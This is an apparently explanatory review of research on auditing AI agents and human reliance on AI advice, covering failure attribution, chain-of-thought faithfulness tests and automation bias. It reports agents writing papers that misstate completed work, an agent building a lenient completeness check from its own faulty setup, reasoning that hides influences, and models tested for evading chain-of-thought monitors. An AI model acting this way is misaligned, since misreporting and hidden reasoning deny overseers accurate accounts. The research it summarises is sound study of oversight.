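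An error in the third experiment shows how such a chain can involve a different participant at each stage. The lead agent confirmed that the minimum step, the smallest distance the beam may move between measurements, was set to 0.01 millimetres. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and the steering agent corrected the program.

A log of settings alone would not have shown the error, because the setting was correct and an agent had checked it. The scientist caught it by looking at what the instrument had done. The scientist caught several other errors in a similar way, including measurements that had drifted towards the wrong kind of crystal structure and orientations that the software had fitted to patterns with no valid peak. The agents more often found faults by reading code and logs.

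Who caught the errors also changed between experiments. In the second, the scientist caught only 4 of the lead agent's 73 errors, while the specialist agents caught 43. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this happened because the lead agent had a smaller working memory in that session and had to condense its history 21 times, and because the specialists corrected many of its statements about their own programs.

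### How reliable the reconstruction is

Agreement between raters can arise by chance, so the study reports Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The pipeline's own two raters agreed closely, with κ of at least 0.86. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because both were the same model. Two human annotators (apparently two of the paper's authors, to judge by their initials) labelled 60 messages by intent and agreed with each other on 57 per cent, a κ of 0.47. The pipeline agreed with them about equally well, at 0.44 and 0.48. The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases.

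It was harder to judge whether a message contained interpretation or only passed something on. Agreement between the two people was low, with a κ of 0.22 on status and similar messages and 0.38 on the rest. The paper's figure that 61 to 67 per cent of messages involved interpretation or judgement is therefore rough, but the findings about who proposed and decided what don't depend on it.

The stricter test checked whole chains, and a chain passed only if every link was right, including who got the credit. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains (86 per cent) and 8 of 13 decision chains (62 per cent). Two OpenAI models, used because the audited agents and the auditor all ran on Anthropic's models, confirmed 79 to 94 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of chain. Counting only the decision chains that both OpenAI models confirmed lowers the share of decisions that drew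 on someone else's input to between 37 and 46 per cent. Most corrections still involved several participants.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Each OpenAI model confirmed 12 of the 13 decision chains that the person judged, but this sample is too small to estimate how much a human check of the whole record would lower the share. The figure could also be too low, because this kind of test can only remove links and the pipeline may have missed some.

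The study covers one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, with no comparison team, so the percentages may not carry over to other groups. It does show that an auditor can recover much of who proposed, decided and corrected what, if the participants communicate mostly in writing and someone keeps everything they write.

### A notebook shared by people and agents

Most workplaces keep patchier records. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) reports an audit of seven months of ordinary notebook use at a materials laboratory, from March to October 2026. Seven people and several language-model agents wrote to the same notebook, and the agents made 26 per cent of its 7,710 changes. The audit traced eight studies from the physical sample to the numbers stored as results.

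People had recorded six of these studies by hand. The notebook filed each measurement under its sample, so the auditors could usually find a sample's raw files, though some attachments were missing. The notebook had no field for the source of a number, so the auditors could not trace which file each number came from. They re-ran the programs that read the instrument files and compared the output with what people had typed.

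| Handwritten studies | Stored numbers | Matched a file | Differed from a file | Nothing to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coatings, etching and friction | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| X-ray optics | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The nine numbers in the last column may be correct. The reading programs did not extract those quantities. The four that differed are hard to interpret. One was a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the stored file now gives 8.97. The file might have changed, the reading program might have changed, or the researcher might have averaged a different set of measurements, and the notebook did not show which. Other entries were plainly wrong, such as a coating 319.4 metres thick.

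The two studies that agents recorded had the opposite weakness. A patient reader could trace every reported number, because the agents named its source file and the accepted analysis in the notebook's text, and the numbers that the auditors spot-checked matched. But the agents put no results in the results table, so a search of it would have found none. One agent created 79 entries and attached 397 files without storing a single value.

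The notebook also lacked a record of some decisions. In one handwritten study, the folder for a curve fit held two fits, one labelled with another sample's code, and nothing showed which the researchers had accepted. Only one of the eight studies recorded why the accepted fit was chosen, in free text written by an agent.

Penkov and Shen then rebuilt the notebook so that each number is stored with its source file, the version of the program that read the file and any choices a person or agent made in producing the number. Such choices can change a result greatly. In one coating measurement, the thickness ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres depending on which parts of the image the analyst compared. In two new studies recorded by agents, the software reproduced all 46 stored values from their sources. The new design still has no field for recording which analysis the researchers accepted.

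The test was short and the agents were given written instructions, so it does not show how well the new notebook would work over months of routine use. The original audit compared numbers with files, so it could not establish whether the measurements were right. Penkov also owns the company that develops the notebook, although the audit's findings about the earlier version were unfavorable.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

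Both audits took considerable effort, and an operator whose agents fail every day would want a quicker method. In automated failure attribution, a program reads the transcript of a failed run and tries to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately made the system fail. Finding a wrong figure in the transcript is not enough, because the figure may have come from an earlier step, or a later agent may have corrected it. In the loan case, 34,000 appears in both the draft and the signed letter, and the right answer is the drafting step.

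Researchers score the two parts of the answer separately. Agent accuracy is how often the program identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it identifies the exact step. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because, if the drafting agent took nine steps, a program could pick the wrong step and still get credit for the agent.

The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. *FALAT* (2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run marked by people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and that some methods did worse than random guessing. It advises keeping people involved in this work.

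By November 2026 the scores were much higher. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) compared their method with ten others, and theirs had the best overall step accuracy with each underlying language model.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
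| LongRCA | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

CoLFA works backwards from the final result. It follows handovers between agents, as well as distinctive numbers and phrases that recur across steps, and keeps only the steps these connect. A language model then reads those steps with a short overview of the whole run. When the model instead read every step in full, its step accuracy on Who&When fell from 46.7 to 39.1 per cent. However, CoLFA cannot identify a step that it left out of the selection.

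Part of the improvement since 2025 came from better language models. One of the original methods, which gives the model the whole transcript, reached 28.3 per cent step accuracy with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests on Who&When supplied the correct answer to the task, which someone investigating a real failure may not have. LongRCA omits the answer and has much longer runs, averaging 156 steps. On LongRCA, CoLFA found the exact step in less than a quarter of runs and came within five steps in 36 per cent.

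The labels in Who&When are people's judgements about cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted known errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. This makes the cause much more certain, although planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors agents make on their own.

These benchmarks also treat each failure as having one culprit. In the loan case, a correct answer in the style of Who&When would name only the drafting agent and leave out the officer who could have stopped the letter. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to know what to repair, though Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether repairing the step their method identifies makes a failed run succeed. But naming only the agent is a poor basis for deciding who should answer to the applicant.

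### Auditing with and without the trace

Keeping full traces is only worthwhile if auditors find more with them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on two systems that run machine-learning studies and write them up as papers. They looked for four flaws: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics and reporting only the best results. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor.

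| What the auditor saw | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was about as accurate as random guessing. With additional material, its accuracy rose most for leaked test data, from 45.5 to 80 per cent. The finished papers omitted details that were visible in the code. In one run, a system slightly beat the reference score, but its paper did not mention that it had tested its method on only part of the data it had been given.

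The experiment shows what one language model could find, and human reviewers might do better or worse. Some flaws occurred too rarely to study, so the researchers planted them and altered the logs to match. False alarms would also matter in practice. If 10 papers in 100 had a given flaw, this auditor would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 without it, so most of its flags would be wrong.

More recent agents still write papers that their own records contradict. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers by nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-ups to existing research in directions set by scientists. A language model compared every paper with its code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90, the paper did not match the code, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed.

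Lee and colleagues also read the full records of 64 runs themselves. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. One agent planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launched the runs, and then built its completeness check from the same program's list. The check therefore counted 41 runs out of 41. As with the minimum step, the confirmation was useless because it relied on the faulty setup. Only a comparison with the original plan revealed the gap.

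In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 256 numerical claims from the same papers to their sources. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run than the paper said. Commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication, but most of these were misattributions. Searching the files for a reported number is a bad test because it accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

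The verdicts also depended on the judge. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model and different software, twice as many passed, but the ranking of the agents' makers did not change. Both judges had access to the same files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether the words around a number fit the result it supposedly came from. Of the 85 claims it certified, people agreed that 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and people could also trace most of the rest (57 per cent in one sample and 72 per cent in another). Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend accepting the checker's certificates as strong evidence and having a person check every other number rather than assuming it is false.

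## Experiments on whether recorded reasons are the real reasons

No file contains the real reason for a decision, so an auditor can't check a stated reason the way they can check a reported number against its source. If the drafting agent writes that it recommended refusal because the income was too low, and the loan officer later says the same, the log shows only that both gave this reason. Researchers therefore test stated reasons indirectly, by changing something that affects the decision and checking whether the stated reasons include it.

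### The hint test

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using a method from Chen and colleagues (2025):

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
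3. If the answer changes to C, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
4. Another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

In the original study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is frank.

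The models in Young's study acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between models and also depended on which hint they were given.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 70% |
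| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. Young reported an acknowledgement rate of 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, probably because the hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgement was broader and the model may have been updated. Scoring the same answers with a different method raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent.

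It also matters which text the auditor reads. In a rough keyword count, about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of the final answers did. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the bank kept the agent's letters but discarded its reasoning, it would lose most of these mentions.

### Influence from emails and files

Agents at work usually encounter such influences in emails and documents they open with a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, together with a cue about the user's leanings. They counted an answer only if it took a side and the same model had stayed uncommitted without the cue. The cue appeared either in the user's message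 or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the user's leanings.

The test was stricter than Young's, because the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often influence went unrecorded:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so).

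If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records this in 60 per cent of those, unrecorded influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded tailoring less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when the model had to infer the preference. Unrecorded influence was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. Ordinary office work often combines the two conditions. If the drafting agent opened an email chain in which a branch manager complained about self-employed borrowers, its reasoning might cite only the applicant's income.

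Most of the evidence on the most capable commercial models comes from their developers. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compared what three companies had published by October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning and less faithful in some scenarios. It also found the model much better at reshaping its reasoning on request. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does. Anthropic's audits still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, but found its reasoning legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

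### The case for using written reasoning anyway

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can fail the hint test by not mentioning the hint and still give faithful reasoning. For example, a hint might prompt the model to reconsider option C, and its reasoning might accurately give the arguments it then found. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier problems, the reasoning may be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

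The hint test also misses some kinds of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman describe two. The model may need to write something to compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers test for the first by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse, and for the second by paraphrasing the reasoning.

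Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question, which was whether a model's explanation helps anyone predict what it will do next. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

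(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the model's own explanations contained some information that an outsider could not have worked out.

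However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men, which contradicted that principle.

### What people say about their own choices

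People's accounts of their choices have similar weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose among four nightgowns or four identical pairs of nylon stockings and then explain their choice. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts that the items on the right were by far the most popular, but nobody gave position as a reason. Shoppers chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost.

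The shoppers' answers may have been less mistaken than they look. Someone who compares the pairs from left to right, and switches whenever the next pair feels at least as good, will end up with the rightmost pair. She could truthfully say she chose by feel, but a shopkeeper could not learn from her answer that moving the stockings would change what sells.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would explain a choice they had not made. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair, and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent remained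 undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

A reader of the transcripts would have had trouble spotting the false explanations. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Other researchers have since found the effect, known as choice blindness, in consumer choices, moral judgements and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

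Critics question whether people fail to notice the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people detect some swaps without saying so. That would change what the experiment shows about the mind, but an auditor would face the same problem, because the record would still contain a sincere-sounding reason for something the person did not choose.

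There is also evidence that people can describe their choices fairly well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people choosing between options such as homes to rent described their decision process more accurately than observers could. The observers also did well, so some of the accuracy may have come from inference. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes Nisbett and Wilson's own point that an accurate report doesn't prove direct access to one's thinking, since people can also work out their reasons from general knowledge of how people behave. An accurate account is useful to an auditor wherever it comes from, but an officer's statement adds little if an outsider could have inferred much the same from the file.

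### When a suggestion becomes the person's own view

The loan officer reads the agent's draft before she forms an opinion, so she may adopt its view without knowing it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested this with 1,506 people, who wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

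Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found the same kind of shift in two experiments on biased autocomplete suggestions, with 2,582 participants. Most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

Both studies measured opinions on public issues soon after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts or how large it would be for a professional applying written rules. They detected the influence by comparing groups. Asking a single participant would not have revealed it, because she would have stated the new opinion as her own. The bank officer might also sincerely say that she refused the loan because the income was too low. Her statement would match the agent's draft, but an auditor could not count it as independent confirmation, because the draft might have shaped her opinion.

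### Working out reasons from a microscope's log

If stated reasons are unreliable, an auditor might try to infer the real ones from what people did. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) examined about 118,000 records that an atomic force microscope had saved between 2023 and 2026. The records contained measurements and settings, from which the researchers could reconstruct much of how people had worked. After moving to a new spot, for instance, operators went straight to a detailed point measurement 90 per cent of the time.

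Retries, in which the operator imaged the same area again with different settings, took more time than any other step. They took up 32 per cent of the measuring time in sessions that people appeared to have run by hand. Each retry implies that someone judged the previous image inadequate, but the files don't record what was wrong with it or why the operator expected the new settings to help. They also don't record whether a person or a script was in charge, so the researchers had to guess from the timing of the measurements. The researchers concluded that saved files generally contain nothing about the reasons for decisions. They did not interview the operators, so the study doesn't show how much people could still have remembered.

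### Recording reasons at the time

Kalinin and colleagues recommend recording reasons as the work happens. For AI systems, the record would include the goal, the evidence, the options considered, the uncertainty and any human override. People would give reasons only for consequential choices, such as stopping an experiment, because nobody could explain every small adjustment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that each explanation should include the identifier of the action it explains, so that the link between them can't later be lost.

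A reason recorded at the time cannot change once the outcome is known. If a loan officer writes "income of 34,000 too low for the repayments" when she signs, she cannot say after a complaint that she was worried about the applicant's other debts. An auditor can also check the income she recorded against the payslips.

But reasons can still be seriously wrong when they are recorded with almost no delay. The people in the face experiment explained their choices while still holding the photograph, and Nisbett and Wilson questioned shoppers right after they had chosen. The language models wrote their reasoning before they answered. None of these experiments compared reasons given at the time with reasons given weeks later, so they can't show how much it helps to record reasons promptly.

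Asking models for better reasons has had mixed results. Gema and colleagues instructed 15 models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence between cues from tools and cues from users in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence from the user's message rose. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

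A log of choices would have helped more in the face experiment. If participants had marked each chosen photograph before handing it back, comparing the marked photographs with the ones they were later shown would have exposed every swap. This is another reason to record the officer's first judgement before she sees the draft, instead of asking her later how the draft influenced her.

### How much weight to give a stated reason

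An admission of improper influence in an agent's reasoning is usually stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose a manager's email improperly influenced 20 of 100 refusals, and the agent's reasoning contains an admission in 70 per cent of those cases, with no false admissions. The auditor finds 14 of them, and 6 remain among the 86 refusals without an admission. The chance of improper influence is therefore 7 per cent for a refusal without an admission, compared with 20 per cent for all refusals. If only 25 per cent of the improperly influenced cases contain an admission, 15 remain among 95, and the chance is 16 per cent.

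Written reasoning may also add little to a good record of inputs and outputs. Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as a monitor to detect tailored answers, first from the context and the answer alone and then with the reasoning as well. They measured how often it rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the reasoning, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning added 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message and no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool. It helped a weaker monitor slightly more, and did so in every condition.

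An auditor can often test an AI system's stated reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes replaying a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards. Because outputs vary, the bank could run the same version of the agent on the same file several times with the manager's email and several times without it. If the recommendation changes consistently, the email affected it, regardless of the recorded reason. This test works only if the bank has kept the inputs, the settings and access to that version of the model.

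An auditor can't rerun the officer in this way, because she remembers the case. The auditor can instead compare her decisions on similar files, some with such an email and some without, though the files may differ in other ways. Her stated reason is a good guide to what to compare. If it conflicts with the logged inputs and actions, the auditor should give more weight to the log. Even if they agree, the auditor should check whether she formed her view before reading the draft.

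## Experiments on how people use machine advice and respond to being held to account

An auditor usually can't tell what the loan officer would have decided without the agent's draft, but experimenters can get this information from their participants by asking them to judge a case before seeing any advice. In the standard design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system, a person makes a first judgement, sees the machine's advice and then makes a final decision. Researchers make some of the advice wrong. They can then count how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one, which is automation bias, and how often people reject a correction they needed.

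For numerical estimates, many researchers use the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60 per cent, the model estimates 80, and she settles on 66. She has moved 6 of a possible 20 points, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.3. That is about the average in research on advice generally, though family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI system averaged about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is usually reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate.

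### Doctors and wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw a reply from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds, and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

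In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians accepted the correction in 110 of these (64 per cent) and rejected it in the other 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (65 per cent) and accepted CORA's bad advice in the other 17. Their reliance was appropriate in the formal sense but produced no synergy, since they did not outperform CORA alone, which the paper's counts imply would have been right in 87.5 per cent of cases.

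Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations had deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and that group scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may come from doctors who recognised the bad recommendations but lacked the help that the other group received.

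Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without advice and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In about 7 per cent of cases, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice from the AI. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some reversals might have happened anyway, since experts can give different estimates when they see the same image twice.

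*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
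|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Laboratory studies with many planted errors can estimate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, but the harm in a real hospital also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist did worse by adopting the AI's error. That is 10 per cent of the readings with wrong advice but 0.2 per cent of all readings. People may also check less carefully when errors are rare, and an experiment with many errors would not show this.

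### Explanations

An explanation can help by giving the reader something to check, but it can also make the advice look more competent even if the reader checks nothing. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer as well as for a right one, so a reader swayed by fluency will agree more often with both.

People seem more likely to check machine advice when checking takes less effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the task from scratch. If the draft refusal gives an income of 34,000 euros and links to the payslip, the officer can check it in seconds, but if it describes the applicant's finances as fragile, she would have to redo the assessment.

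Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source CORA cited supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

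The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 66 per cent of the others. But when a wrong answer also appeared to have support, the physicians gave up 15 of their 23 right answers. The citations may not have caused this, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary them at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The second row is also based on only 48 decisions.

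Randomised experiments give mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without help, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

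| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

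The list of five diagnoses resembles how doctors are taught to reason, which may have made it persuasive. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Some of its benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. However, this restriction also removed the cases in which the format mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

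### Displayed confidence

A machine could instead show how likely its advice is to be right, so that people know which advice to check more carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a version of this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and in three of these its recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

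The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so it was more like a second opinion than a model's confidence in its own answer. It would fail if all three made the same error as ChatGPT, and planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. The trial also can't separate the benchmark figure's contribution to the gain from the traffic light's.

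Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) that showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust, but calibrated trust was not enough to improve the joint decisions. A person who knows the machine is probably wrong still has to find the right answer. If the officer sees a warning beside the income figure, she can check the payslips, but a warning beside the estimated chance of repayment helps her less if she can't estimate that chance better than the model can.

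### A judgement before the advice

Interface designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can continue. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, such features have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice does not always stop people from abandoning a correct one. All the physicians in the CORA study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Committing first might also make people cling to their own mistakes. The CORA physicians rejected 61 correct suggestions, and the knee MRI radiologists, who also answered first, rejected 238. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so it is unclear whether committing first caused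 the rejections.

The case for recording a first judgement at the bank is therefore stronger for auditing than for accuracy.

### Making people pause

Another way to slow people down is to ask them questions about the advice before they can accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both. A control group answered no questions.

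Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both sets of questions brought no further benefit. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a firm that picked a design by asking its staff might have picked the less effective one. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, similarly found that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

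*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. By contrast, *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three features meant to force participants to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and these features worked especially badly for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

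A pause probably helps only if it directs attention to something the person can check. An officer who is asked "What does this refusal assume about the applicant's income?" might look at the payslips. She probably would not if the prompt were only "Are you sure?", which she might see two hundred times a day.

### Agents that ask for permission

People in these experiments made a few dozen decisions at most, but coding agents, which write software and run commands on a person's computer, can ask for approval hundreds of times in one session. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 per cent.

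People may approve almost every request because almost all of them are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore had a research firm plant a dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

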